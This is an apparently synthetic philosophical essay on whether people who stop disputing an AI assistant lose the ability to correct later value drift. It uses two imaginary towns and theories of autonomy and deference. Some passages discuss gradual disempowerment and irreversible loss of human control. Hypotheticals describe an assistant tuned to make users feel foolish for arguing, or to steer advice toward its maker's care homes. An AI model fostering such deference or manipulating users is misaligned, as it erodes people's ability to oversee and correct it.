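# Losing the disposition to contest AI, and what it does to the correction of later value changes

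## The argument and the terms it uses

People who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) for years may come to care less about privacy, thrift or looking after their parents. They may also come to think that an AI's conclusions are not theirs to dispute. One argument about AI's effects on society holds that this last change is a worse kind of change than the others. Someone who has grown careless about money can notice it, regret it and go back to saving. According to the argument, such recoveries depend on a readiness to dispute an AI's judgments, so people who lose that readiness correct neither the loss itself nor later changes in their values.

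A *first-order value* is a value about how to live or what the world should be like, such as privacy, thrift or care for parents. An *agency value* is a value about who should judge and decide, such as the view that people should make up their own minds or may dispute an AI's advice. *Deference* means letting another's judgment settle a question instead of one's own.

### Two towns

Alder and Birch are imaginary towns of about the same size, and most households in both have used the same AI assistant for ten years. People ask it about money, schools and what to do when a father can no longer manage the stairs. Each piece of advice it gives about ageing parents is sensible. It tells a daughter with two jobs that she is exhausted, that the nearby care home has a good record, and that a weekly call does much of the good of a visit. It never tells anyone that they owe their parents nothing. Yet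 over the ten years, the sense of duty to care for parents weakens by roughly the same amount in both towns.

Suppose also that most people in each town would reject this change if they thought it over with the facts in front of them. The argument depends on this assumption because it is about *correction*, which means reversing a value change that the people concerned would reject on informed reflection. If Alder's families decided on such reflection that professional care served their parents better than resentful visits, there would be nothing to correct. Nora Ammann's series of posts *The Value Change Problem* makes a similar distinction, holding that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. On this view, a town that kept its old values forever would not count as a success.

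The drift in the example of the towns is an assumption, though it has some support. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward personal focus. The example assumes that years of such shifts add up to a lasting one, but they might instead fade between conversations.

The towns differ in people's attitude toward the assistant. Both rely on it equally heavily, but people in Alder argue with it and sometimes overrule it. People in Birch had stopped thinking it was their place to dispute its conclusions well before its advice on parents had any effect. Objecting would seem slightly absurd to them, like arguing with a tide table, though no law forbids it and they aren't afraid to do it.

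For people to reverse the change, they have to get through five steps.

| Step | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | A nurse at the care home remarks that Sunday visitors have halved, and families recognise themselves. | The nurse there makes the same remark, and families recognise themselves. |
| Judging it bad | Several families conclude that they have let their parents down. | Some feel uneasy. Many of them ask the assistant whether the unease has any basis, and accept its answer. |
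| Thinking oneself entitled to object | They take it for granted that advice on family duty is theirs to dispute. | Even those who stay uneasy do not think the matter is theirs to dispute. |
| Acting | They overrule the assistant at home, write to the company that runs it and raise it with the town council. | Nobody does anything. |
| Being heard | The council takes it up, and the company revises how the assistant handles such questions. | The council would have listened, but no complaint arrives. |

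In Birch, the process breaks down at the third step, and the two steps after it fail only because they have nothing to work on. The second step is also less certain than it looks. If people in Birch privately judge the change to be bad but feel unentitled to say so, one frank conversation among neighbours might restart the process. If they have left the judging itself to the assistant, they have no private unease for a conversation to bring out. How hard the deference is to undo therefore depends a good deal on how deep it goes.

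The sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described a similar sequence in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, which traces how an injury turns into a dispute. The injured person has to see the experience as an injury (naming), hold somebody responsible (blaming) and ask that party for a remedy (claiming). A dispute exists once the other party refuses. Their example is the shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and for years took it for granted that ten years of the work would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only when the workers stopped taking this for granted.

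Two observations by Felstiner and colleagues make Alder look worse in the comparison between the towns. First, only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes, and most of the others drop out before any official hears of them. Alder's correction process therefore misses most injuries even when everyone is still ready to object. Second, a grievance, as they define it, needs a party at fault and a belief that something might be done, so a complaint about the weather or inflation does not qualify. A slow drift through thousands of reasonable answers is rather like inflation in this respect, and people in Alder could be perfectly willing to object to it and still find no one to blame.

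Felstiner, Abel and Sarat also warn against reading silence as contentment. They thought that research on the early stages of disputes might show that too little conflict surfaces in society, because people never perceive or pursue many of the wrongs done to them. An official who judged towns by counting complaints would rank Birch as the happier town because it has fewer of them.

Their sequence has no separate step for thinking oneself entitled to object, which is where Birch fails. That idea is more developed in moral philosophy. In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (1991) puzzles over a submissive housewife who gives up only her own interests. Something seems wrong with her attitude, yet it is hard to see what right anyone else has to complain. Hill's *Self-respect reconsidered* describes one way of lacking self-respect as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights, either from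 not knowing that one has them or from knowing it and valuing them too little. Birch could contain both sorts of people. Telling residents that they can challenge the assistant's advice would be enough for those who had never heard it, but would not change those who already know and don't value it.

The parallel has a limit, because Hill's cases concern a person's standing among equals, and following a surgeon's advice on surgery is not servile. If the assistant knows more about dementia care than anyone in Birch, it makes sense to defer to it on that subject. It is much less clear what knowing more would mean when the question is whether a son owes his mother a visit.

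### The argument in steps

Set out in premises, with the conclusions marked, the argument runs as follows.

1. People reliably correct a value change that they would reject on reflection only if enough of them are disposed to contest it.
2. A change in a first-order value leaves that disposition in place.
3. A change in agency values of the kind that Birch went through removes it.
4. So Birch's change in agency values persists, because what would have reversed it has gone (from 1 and 3).
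5. So later changes in other values persist too (from 1, 3 and 4).
6. So losing the disposition is worse in kind than an ordinary change of values, which people can still undo (from 2, 4 and 5).

Premise 1 needs the word "reliably" because values sometimes change back by luck, without anyone contesting the change. If care homes doubled their fees, families in Birch might take their parents in again, and the sense of duty might return with the daily habit of caring. That would count as correction, since it would undo a value change that people would have rejected anyway, but the argument concerns what happens without such luck.

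Premise 3 has a gap because it depends on the assumption that in most people, given time, dispositions come to match agency values. An agency value is a view about who should judge, while a disposition is a readiness to do something, and a person can have one without the other. Someone may firmly believe that people should think for themselves but have lost the habit, or may think the assistant always knows best but argue with it anyway out of bad temper. Experiments on how often people follow an AI's wrong advice are relevant, but they measure conduct, so researchers have to infer the values and dispositions behind it.

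Premise 2 may be the easiest of the three to attack, even though it looks the least controversial. A first-order change might itself make people less willing to dispute that change.

Lines 4 and 5 are separate claims, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Line 4, the *self-entrenchment claim*, is that losing the disposition to contest AI removes what would have reversed that loss. Line 5, the *later-correction claim*, is that the loss also leaves later changes in other values uncorrected.

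The self-entrenchment claim holds only if people lose the disposition to contest their use of the assistant as well as its advice. Suppose that people in Birch never dispute the assistant's conclusions about their parents but still argue hotly at meetings over whether the school should use it. They have kept the readiness that matters for this claim, because they can still ask whether the town relies on the assistant too much, and so can change their minds. The claim also assumes that nothing else, such as a scandal, a company failure or a generation embarrassed by its parents' reverence for the assistant, would bring the disposition back.

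*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses ways in which AI could bring about human extinction or permanent loss of control. One is accumulated delegation, in which each decision to hand something over is reasonable but the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions. The paper uses $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ as shorthand for effective human agency at a given time, on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). Permanent disempowerment requires both a low value and no realistic means of ever raising it again. The self-entrenchment claim is strong because it infers the second condition from the loss of the disposition to contest AI, on the grounds that once people stop contesting, they have also lost the means of recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not draw this inference, and allows that dependence need not end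 in disempowerment. The inference is also close to the idea of lock-in, a state in which a feature of society has become very unlikely to change for a very long time.

The later-correction claim requires that the loss of the disposition to contest AI last long enough to overlap with later value changes, though it need not be permanent. The loss must also cover the subject matter of those changes, and there must be no one else to correct them.

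Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose the county sends inspectors to Birch every few years. They interview residents at length, find out which drifts in family life people would reject on reflection, and reverse them. Residents accept the inspectors' findings as placidly as they accept the assistant's. Their deference never ends, so the self-entrenchment claim is true of them, but the inspectors still correct their other values. Now suppose there are no inspectors and the deference fades by itself after twenty years. The self-entrenchment claim is then false of Birch, but nobody corrected anything during those twenty years, and many of the parents whom the town neglected at the start have died. A critic who shows that people recover the habit of disputing AI would therefore rebut line 4 but leave much of line 5 intact. The recovery would cast doubt on line 6, because a loss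 that ends after twenty years is very harmful without obviously being different in kind.

### What counts as a disposition to contest

The *disposition to contest* is a standing readiness to question an AI's judgment, object to it and act on the objection when there is reason to. Several things resemble it, and some are much easier to observe.

Ruth, a retired geriatric nurse in Birch, is an example of someone who has the ability to contest an AI but would never use it. She could find the flaws in an AI assistant's plan for her father in ten minutes, and she found flaws in senior doctors' plans during her career. But it doesn't occur to her that this plan is hers to criticise.

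Ruth's case falls outside at least one recent definition of disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, counts people as disempowered when, for example, they come away with inaccurate beliefs or with value judgments that are not authentically theirs. The definition covers outcomes rather than capacities, so losing a skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that standard, Ruth is not disempowered as long as the assistant's plan fits the facts and her values. But the disposition to contest concerns what she would do if the plan were bad, so she could lack it for years without anything going wrong.

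Tom, in Alder, has the opposite problem. An automated system at his mother's insurer has cut her hours of home help. He has the disposition to object, and he tries to, but he lacks the opportunity because the insurer's letter gives no address for appeals and there is no other channel.

The opportunity to contest an AI is a matter of degree, because a channel for doing so may exist but take too much effort to use. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which presents an AI tool for making sense of court judgments, argues that keeping a user "in the loop" is not enough if challenging the AI's interpretation is too difficult. Users need to be able to bypass the explanation, return to the judgment itself, look at other evidence and reach their own conclusion, so the tool keeps the judgment on the same screen. However, its evaluation did not systematically confront participants with known AI errors, so it provides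 more evidence about whether people could object than about whether they would.

These two conditions are distinct, but a town that closes its channels may well lose its readiness later. Felstiner and colleagues argue that a grievance requires a belief that something might be done, and Tom will find that belief hard to keep up after his fifth unanswered letter.

A single act proves little about whether someone is disposed to contest AI. A woman in Birch once shouted at the assistant for getting her mother's medication wrong, and apologised to it afterwards. A man in Alder has accepted three hundred recommendations in a row because none of them gave him cause to object. *Who's in Charge?* describes someone who values a forest but is short of time, so asks an AI to draft a public comment defending it. The request alone doesn't show whether that person would have sent back a draft that misstated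 their view, and for privacy reasons the study's evidence came from single conversations.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that to trust something is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. People can trust a climbing rope in this way, or the ground, or an online calendar. Such trust is a general disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees and can survive occasional doubt, which is why one act proves so little. People can also rely on something without trusting it in this sense. A walker crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at every step. Similarly, Alder can depend on the assistant as heavily as Birch does and still dispute it.

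The attitude in Birch goes a little further than trust in this sense. A climber who never thinks about the rope would still consider it appropriate to inspect it, and feels betrayed when it fails. People in Birch also think that checking is not their business, and they could go on thinking so after a failure. Critics of the whole argument can draw on Nguyen's point that limited creatures cannot question everything, and often have to stop questioning some things to think about others. Some loss of readiness to contest AI would then be a sensible way to manage attention. Defenders of the argument have to show that the loss in Birch is different, presumably because it extends to questions of value and to the reliance on AI itself.

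General distrust is different from a disposition to contest AI. Someone who believes that doctors, newspapers and AI assistants all lie may never open the assistant, and so never see any advice to contest. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, distinguish distrust from vigilance, meaning watchfulness against being misinformed. They write that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where people can move among strangers without fear because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going. This attention is mostly unconscious and sharpens when somebody lurches.

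The disposition to contest is a readiness to object when there is reason to, and it seems to depend on this kind of watchfulness, because a person who never looks for a reason will not find one. Sperber and colleagues raise this problem against the view that people believe by default and turn critical only when circumstances call for it, asking how such people would recognise those circumstances.

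The evidence for belief by default came from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and co-workers. They showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the falsity of such a sentence has no consequences for anyone. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as that Patrick is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared. People appear to check what they care about, which is partly reassuring for Alder. But this also suggests that as people care less about their duties to parents, they will check advice on the subject less closely, which makes premise 2 harder to defend.

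Finally, contrariness can look like the disposition to contest AI. A teenager in Alder does the opposite of whatever the assistant recommends. His objections don't depend on reasons, so a town full of people like him would reject good advice as readily as bad, and would correct its values only by accident.

### Where the concern comes from

The wider worry behind the argument is called gradual disempowerment. In the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements in AI could cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and nation-states, even if no AI ever seizes control, and that the loss could become effectively irreversible. They contrast this with the better-known scenario in which a powerful AI takes over abruptly.

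The argument starts from how people keep systems such as the economy and the state roughly in line with their interests. They have explicit control through voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because an economy or state that cannot run without human labour and thinking has to serve people reasonably well. As AI takes over that labour and thinking, both kinds of control weaken. The effects spread between domains, because economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people buy and vote.

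This comes closest to Birch on the subject of culture. Until recently, people had to produce and pass on every story, custom and piece of advice, which gave them some control over what survived. That control weakens once AI systems write much of the material and other AI systems take it up. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that transmission from machine to machine would eventually bypass human influence, and that unconstrained moral drift would probably lead to a future that looks "alien and wrong" from today's perspective.

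People could become less able to resist AI even if no one takes away their rights. A vote checks the system only to the extent that the voter wants something the system doesn't already provide, and voters get many of their wants, and their sense of what is worth fighting for, from the culture around them. If AI produces that culture, people may keep all their formal powers and use them to approve what is happening.

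But most of the case for gradual disempowerment depends on steps other than the one that fails in Birch. In the same interview, Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. He predicts that once AI does the work and the fighting, many people without jobs will turn to activism, and governments will restrict their freedoms to cope. Politicians will keep promising human oversight without delivering it. In that forecast, people contest more than ever but nobody has to listen, so a whole country is in Tom's position. Humanity could lose control this way while still being disposed to contest AI, and it could also lose that disposition while every channel for contesting stayed open.

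The paper leaves much about values unargued. It judges social systems by human preferences, and the harm it describes is that these systems drift away from those preferences. But if culture changes what people prefer, the standard changes too. After ten years Birch prefers fewer visits, and an assistant that arranges fewer visits serves the town's preferences exactly. Calling that a harm requires a way to tell which preference changes count against the system, and the definition of correction provides one with the phrase "would reject on informed reflection". Kulveit and colleagues also don't rank value changes by kind, so the claim that losing an agency value is worse than losing a first-order value goes beyond their paper and needs its own defence.

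When Wiblin asked what moral view lay behind the worry, Duvenaud mostly declined to pick one. He said the aim should be for something like existing humans to decide roughly what happens with the future, rather than leaving it to a competitive race whose result no one endorses. This answer is attractive because no one has to settle moral theory first. But it places value on agency and assumes that people want to decide. If residents of Birch were offered the choice, they would pass it to the assistant. They might add that they are glad to be people who defer, which is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. We can't tell from Duvenaud's answer whether to respect that reply or count it as part of the damage.

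## Whether people who endorse their own deference have lost their autonomy

If people in Birch are glad to defer to the assistant, it is hard to say whether they have lost their autonomy, or government of their own lives. They want to live by the assistant's conclusions, and someone who lives exactly as she wants to live seems to govern herself. Line 6 of the argument depends partly on whether endorsing one's own deference is enough for autonomy. If it is, then losing the disposition to contest AI is one more change in what people want, and anyone who calls it worse in kind than other such changes has to point to its effects.

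Many philosophers hold that something like endorsement is enough for autonomy. On these accounts of *procedural autonomy*, whether a person governs herself depends on how she came to hold her values or whether she endorses them, whatever those values are.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, and it is a *second-order volition* when the person wants a certain desire to be their will. Course notes from Pomona College explain the difference with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving to understand it, but has no wish to take drugs. The doctor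 has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature without them a wanton. A wanton may be very clever about getting what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt's three drug addicts all give in to the same craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it, so when he gives in, it makes some sense for him to say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict has no view on whether the craving should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. He takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. But he still lacks free will, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, because it is only by luck that the desire that moves him is the one he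 approves of. He would take the drug even if he came to hate the craving.

Each of Frankfurt's addicts has a counterpart in Birch. One man wishes he could choose a school without asking the assistant, but asks it anyway. His neighbour asks it too and has never wondered whether he should. Ruth, the retired nurse, could find the flaws in the assistant's plan for her father but never looks for them. She might be proud of deferring and think that arguing with the assistant is for vain people. On Frankfurt's account, Ruth follows the plan freely. Whether her will is also free depends on whether she would stop deferring if she no longer wanted to defer. If ten years of habit would keep her deferring anyway, she is in the willing addict's position.

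The self-entrenchment claim concerns a different case, in which Ruth could stop deferring if she wanted to, but nothing will ever lead her to want to. Frankfurt's account gives no reason to call her unfree, because she has the will she wants, and it would change if her second-order volition changed.

In a footnote, Frankfurt raises a case that is even closer to Birch. Suppose that A admires B so much that A wants to be moved by whatever moves B, without knowing what that is. Normally, someone who wants a desire to be their will already has that desire, but A may not. Frankfurt calls such cases non-standard and doesn't discuss them further, but in Birch they are common. A resident who wants to want whatever the assistant recommends next year approves of the source of her future desires, but she accepts those desires without being able to examine them, because she doesn't have them yet.

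### What makes the approval one's own

A second-order volition is itself a desire, which leads to the *regress objection*. If Ruth's wish to follow the plan needs her approval before it counts as her own, then her wish to be a deferential person seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Gary Watson pressed this objection in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that second-order volitions are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict gives none of the competing desires special authority. Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that second-order desires can also conflict with each other, and it then seems that only still higher desires could settle the conflict.

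The regress matters in practice in Birch. Ruth may be proud of deferring because the assistant has spent ten years gently praising people who take good advice. If so, her deference and her approval of it have the same source.

Frankfurt saw the problem in 1971. He wrote that a person could in theory keep forming desires of ever higher orders, and that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" prevent it. He argued that a decisive commitment ends the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has decided that there is nothing further to ask about that wish, and his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Frankfurt later developed the idea in terms of wholeheartedness and satisfaction, though Peeters questions how far this succeeded.

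Decisiveness is a poor test for Birch, however. Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, and he puts no essential restriction on their basis. In a town halfway to Birch's condition, where people defer but feel uneasy about it, residents would do badly by this standard because they are in conflict with themselves. They would pass once the unease had gone. So people's endorsement looks better by this test the more completely they lose the disposition to contest AI.

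Wieland's *The Abnegated Self* gives a more general reason to doubt that endorsement can detect this kind of loss. Suppose that I want whatever B wants, and treat reasons as mine only if they are B's. My second-order desires then organise my first-order ones as Frankfurt requires, but I have taken all of them from B. I can get other supposed marks of a strong self from B too. My reasons will fit my desires if B's do, and my life story will be coherent if B's is. Wieland therefore adds that these features must come from the person's own first-person perspective, which seems right but restates the problem. Nearly everyone first got their perspective from other people, so we still need to know which kinds of borrowing undermine autonomy.

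Other philosophers have tried to stop the regress by looking at how people arrive at their attitudes. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls this response "procedural" and associates it with Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. The paper contrasts it with the "structural" response of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, on which autonomy depends on how a person's attitudes fit together at the time.

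Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, provided that the process of identifying meets procedural constraints. The main one is that nothing influences the process in a way that makes it alien to the person. Ruth's approval of her deference would violate this constraint if an assistant had manipulated her into it, but not if the assistant had earned it by being right. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions without being autonomous.

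Dworkin later came to think that identification was the wrong test of autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. On this view, autonomy depends on being able to ask whether to keep acting for one's present reasons, whatever the answer. This avoids the odd result that a person could become autonomous just by learning to like a restriction.

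On this later view, Ruth keeps her autonomy even though she defers, and her pride in deferring makes no difference. She judged other people's plans for her whole career and could judge this one, so she still has the capacity but never uses it. She would lose her autonomy only if years of disuse wore that capacity away. A disposition is easier to lose than a capacity, so Birch could have lost the disposition and kept the capacity.

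Christman's test, as he develops it in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), is historical. We imagine a person reflecting on one of her values in light of how she came to hold it. The value is autonomously hers if nothing distorts her reflection and she would not feel alienated from the value, meaning that she would not repudiate it or want to be rid of it. She need not actually reflect in this way.

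How well Birch does on this test depends on its past. In one version, the company that runs the assistant noticed that argumentative customers cancelled their subscriptions, and trained the assistant to make arguing feel foolish. Many residents would presumably be appalled to learn this. In another, the assistant was right about boilers, tax and rashes so often that people gradually stopped arguing about anything. Someone who learned that she had become deferential this way might not mind.

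A problem arises when Ruth reads the first history and, as usual, asks the assistant whether it should bother her. The assistant correctly explains that most of her values have commercial influences somewhere in their past, and she feels fine again. Whether she passes the test depends on whether her deference distorts her reflection. If it does, no deeply deferential person can pass, so the test excludes one kind of value and is no longer neutral about content. If it doesn't, her deference can lead her to approve of the history that produced it.

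### The Deferential Wife

The usual test case for these theories is Hill's submissive housewife, whom later philosophers call the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and ranks them below her husband's when she does. She is glad and proud to serve him, and does not defer on some matters in exchange for his deference on others.

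Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, simplifies the case further by assuming that the wife faces no threat of violence or ruinous divorce and is not making the best of bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, since most women who accept unequal relationships have few good alternatives. He assumes it anyway because he wants to isolate the kind of oppression that would lie in the wife's own values, unlike the external problem of someone who hands a purse to a mugger. The description of Birch specifies that no law forbids objecting and that nobody is afraid to object for a similar reason.

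Under these assumptions, endorsement theories provide almost no grounds for objecting to the marriage. The wife can reflect on her deference and approve of it wholeheartedly. She may have reasons for it, such as a settled view of what wives owe their husbands, which she may have learned at home and at school, as other people learned to value honesty. Garnett concludes that no prominent modern theory of the true self can systematically exclude deferential attitudes from that self.

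Some philosophers accept this result and call the wife autonomous. Others conclude from it that the theories are wrong, and Garnett argues that they then face a dilemma.

On one view, autonomy is rule by one's real self. Modern theories identify that self by the structure or history of a person's attitudes, without positing an inner self separate from their psychology. But people can come to identify with almost anything, and a wish to serve can be as deep as any other. If the wife's wish to serve is fundamental to who she is, then on this view her real self is in charge when she defers. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self.

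If autonomy depends on the content of one's values, one could say, for example, that the wife lacks autonomy because she is wrong about the moral standing of women. That would be a reason to condemn the marriage, but it is unclear why her error would make her less self-governing. A country can govern itself badly, and presumably so can a person. Tracking the truth about values and governing oneself are both good, but a defender of this view has to show that they are the same good. Garnett calls this the intension problem.

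A narrower version of the content view counts only false beliefs that lead to subordination and help to perpetuate oppression. Garnett objects that this confuses present and future self-government. A person who believes she ought to sell herself into servitude tomorrow, a sale that John Stuart Mill discussed, may not govern herself for long, but it doesn't follow that she fails to govern herself today. His objection applies with some force to the argument about AI, which also judges a change by what it will do later. Defenders of line 6 can accept that the people of Birch governed themselves when they gave up contesting, but they then need to explain what else was wrong with the change.

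### Choosing a life of deference

Garnett treats self-rule as the absence of rule by other people, so he no longer has to find the wife's real self. He only has to show that her attitudes put her under somebody else's rule, which he tries to do with his definition of *practical deference*. A person B has this disposition towards another person A if B treats A's wanting something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about.

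The argument depends mainly on the phrase "whatever the thing is". If the husband had wanted other guests or another dress, the wife would have had an equally strong reason to provide those. Similarly, a robber's threat gives the victim a strong reason to hand over money, but it would give an equally strong reason to hand over a ring or stand on one leg if the robber demanded that instead. The wife's deference shapes her reasons in the same way that the threat shapes the victim's, although no one is threatening her.

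Garnett distinguishes this from love. In an example that could come from Birch, a woman finds her elderly father difficult but considers taking him into her home. She is obeying him if she does so simply because he wants it, but caring for him if she does so because she thinks it best for him. In the second case, she should refuse if he would be better off in a good care home. Devotion to another person's interests can be unfair or exploitative, but Garnett denies that it reduces autonomy, since otherwise the parents of babies would have very little autonomy.

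Garnett treats the wife's choice of marriage differently. He compares her to a soldier who has always dreamed of military service and enlists freely. Once at the front the soldier has to follow orders, but he is living the life he chose. In terms Garnett borrows from Clare Chambers, the soldier has *second-order autonomy*, which concerns the choice of a way of life, but lacks *first-order autonomy*, which concerns the choices made within it. The Deferential Wife is in the same position. Her deference is her own doing, because nothing external stops her from setting her husband's wishes aside and acting on other reasons. But in each deferential choice she puts his will in place of her own.

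Garnett argues that a life can be freely chosen without being fully self-authored. For example, a young man who dreams of architecture takes over the family farm because he believes in obeying his father. He never thinks he chose wrongly, yet he often imagines the life he would have had. He is like a novelist who freely decides to write up somebody else's plot, and whose book is therefore partly ghost-written.

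This explains, without calling the wife brainwashed, why she seems both to direct her life and not to. It also lets Garnett criticise the life while respecting her choice of it. He holds that deference makes a life worse in one respect, but allows that some deferential lives may be better overall than some independent ones. People in Birch could accept all this and still defend their deference on the grounds that they sleep better.

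Garnett's account is hard to apply to Birch because the assistant may not want anything. Practical deference is deference to a will, which Garnett distinguishes from deference to expert judgment. He allows that deference to expert judgment can also undermine autonomy, but offers no theory of when it does. People in Birch follow the assistant's conclusions about what is best, which looks like deference to judgment. If no will lies behind the advice, nobody rules them in Garnett's sense.

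We can test this by supposing the residents learn that the assistant's maker owns a share of the local care homes and has adjusted the advice to keep them full. If people in Birch then stop following the advice, they had been relying on what they took to be good judgment. If they carry on because they still think it isn't their place to object, they are close to obeying the company. Garnett's definition allows A to be a corporate agent, so carrying on in this way would count as practical deference.

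The residents' own explanations would not settle whether they have lost their autonomy. Garnett warns that good reasons can conceal deference, and that the person deferred to may have supplied some of them. A telling sign is that someone always finds reasons for whatever the other person wants, and hardly responds when people question those reasons.

Garnett points out that practical deference cannot run both ways, because if two people each want only whatever the other wants, neither can form a desire about anything else. An assistant designed to satisfy preferences would face a similar problem if it served residents who prefer whatever it recommends. In practice it would still produce answers, so something else must determine them, perhaps a default setting or a pattern in its training data. Nobody in Birch, and possibly nobody at the company, would have chosen that setting or pattern.

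### Being answerable to critics

Andrea Westlund's proposal comes closest to the disposition to contest. In *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), she argues that autonomy requires a disposition to hold oneself answerable to outside criticism of the commitments that guide one's actions. Four philosophers discussed the idea in a symposium, including Benson in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (2011). Westlund responded in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011).

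The proposal grew out of the regress problem. According to Bratman, some higher-order policies speak for a person because they help to hold her life together over time. In her contribution to the symposium, Stoljar recounts Westlund's reply that a woman's depression about her weight may lead her to adopt an exercise policy that organises her life for years, and a friend might still say that this is the depression speaking. Similarly, deeply deferential people have a policy of deferring to someone, and any basis they have for it is itself deferential. When challenged, they repeat that person's view.

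Westlund describes two fundamentalist women who accept the same subordinate position. Only one is prepared to take up her critics' objections and respond, even if they never convince her. Westlund counts only that woman as autonomous, although their values are identical. She intends this readiness to respond as a formal condition of autonomy, so it rules out no particular value, not even a belief in one's own subordination.

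She also distinguishes deference that destroys autonomy from deference that doesn't by how deep it goes. In the deep kind, a woman hears every challenge to her commitments as addressed through her to someone else. She may be perfectly able to weigh objections and construct arguments, but she doesn't expect herself to. A less deeply deferential woman might defer to her husband in everything and still feel that she owes her sister an explanation.

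Birch contains both kinds of resident. Those who take their unease about their parents to the assistant are passing the challenge along, as Westlund describes. Others might defend their reliance on the assistant to a visiting cousin, concede a point or two, and lie awake thinking about it. These residents would count as autonomous even if they never overruled the assistant.

So answerability and the disposition to contest overlap but differ. Someone is answerable if she is open to criticism of her own commitments, and she contests an AI when she criticizes its judgment and acts on that criticism. The cousin's hosts are answerable for deferring but may never object to any advice, while the contrary teenager in Alder objects to everything without being answerable to anyone. Someone who stays seriously open to criticism of her reliance on AI would probably become more willing to dispute it,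 but this is a guess about psychology and doesn't follow from Westlund's account.

The attitude behind answerability also closely resembles the disposition to contest. Westlund describes it as humility, meaning that one accepts that one may be unable to defend some of one's commitments. She thinks too much confidence can therefore destroy autonomy as surely as too little. A town that never questioned the assistant because it was sure it had chosen wisely would fail to be autonomous for this reason.

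Benson's objection concerns the step at which correction breaks down in Birch, that of thinking oneself entitled to object. He argues that people can hold themselves answerable only if they already see themselves as competent and worthy to answer, so Westlund's account is more substantive than she admits. Westlund agrees that severe self-doubt can undermine autonomy, but says it would do so on almost any formal theory, because it disables the abilities that all such theories require. She is reluctant to tie answerability to any specific belief about oneself, since people are too complicated for that. If she is right, telling people in Birch that their opinions count may be neither necessary nor sufficient to make them answerable again.

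In his comment, Christman asks what purpose the outside critics serve. If they are there to make sure that people have thought their commitments through, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions just as well. He meant this as a problem for the claim that autonomy is essentially social, because the need for such questions would then imply nothing about relations between people. In 2011 such a machine was hypothetical, but the assistant in Birch could easily ask Ruth every evening why she wants what she wants.

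Westlund replies that answerability takes more than skill at weighing reasons. An answerable person also feels that she owes a response to those who can legitimately ask for one. On that view, the evening questions would help Ruth only if she felt bound to answer them herself. If she answered each one with what she believed the assistant thought, the exercise would give her no outside perspective. An assistant that asks good questions might therefore keep people reasoning well without making them any less deferential to it.

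Stoljar worries about dispositions that are never exercised. People who face oppressive ideologies may rarely be asked to justify themselves, and a girl who gets no schooling may never develop the disposition at all. Westlund answers that someone who is answerable but unchallenged still differs importantly from someone who is not answerable at all, because the former is open to rethinking. She adds that most people hold some values that nobody has ever questioned. This seems fair for one person at one time, but Stoljar's worry is more serious over a generation, because children in Birch would grow up among adults who never ask them to defend a decision the assistant has made.

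In the same symposium, James Rocha objects that Westlund's account counts too many people as autonomous. It would include a woman under the Taliban who has absorbed its values and can defend them against any challenge. Rocha thinks the harm lies in the values themselves, which turn the woman against her own worth. He would not call her autonomous, but he would still treat her with respect, because she is capable of autonomy and only respectful persuasion could help her reach it. Westlund accepts that oppression may damage answerability more often than people like to think. But she does not accept that the origin of a person's values can deprive her of autonomy if she is open to criticism.

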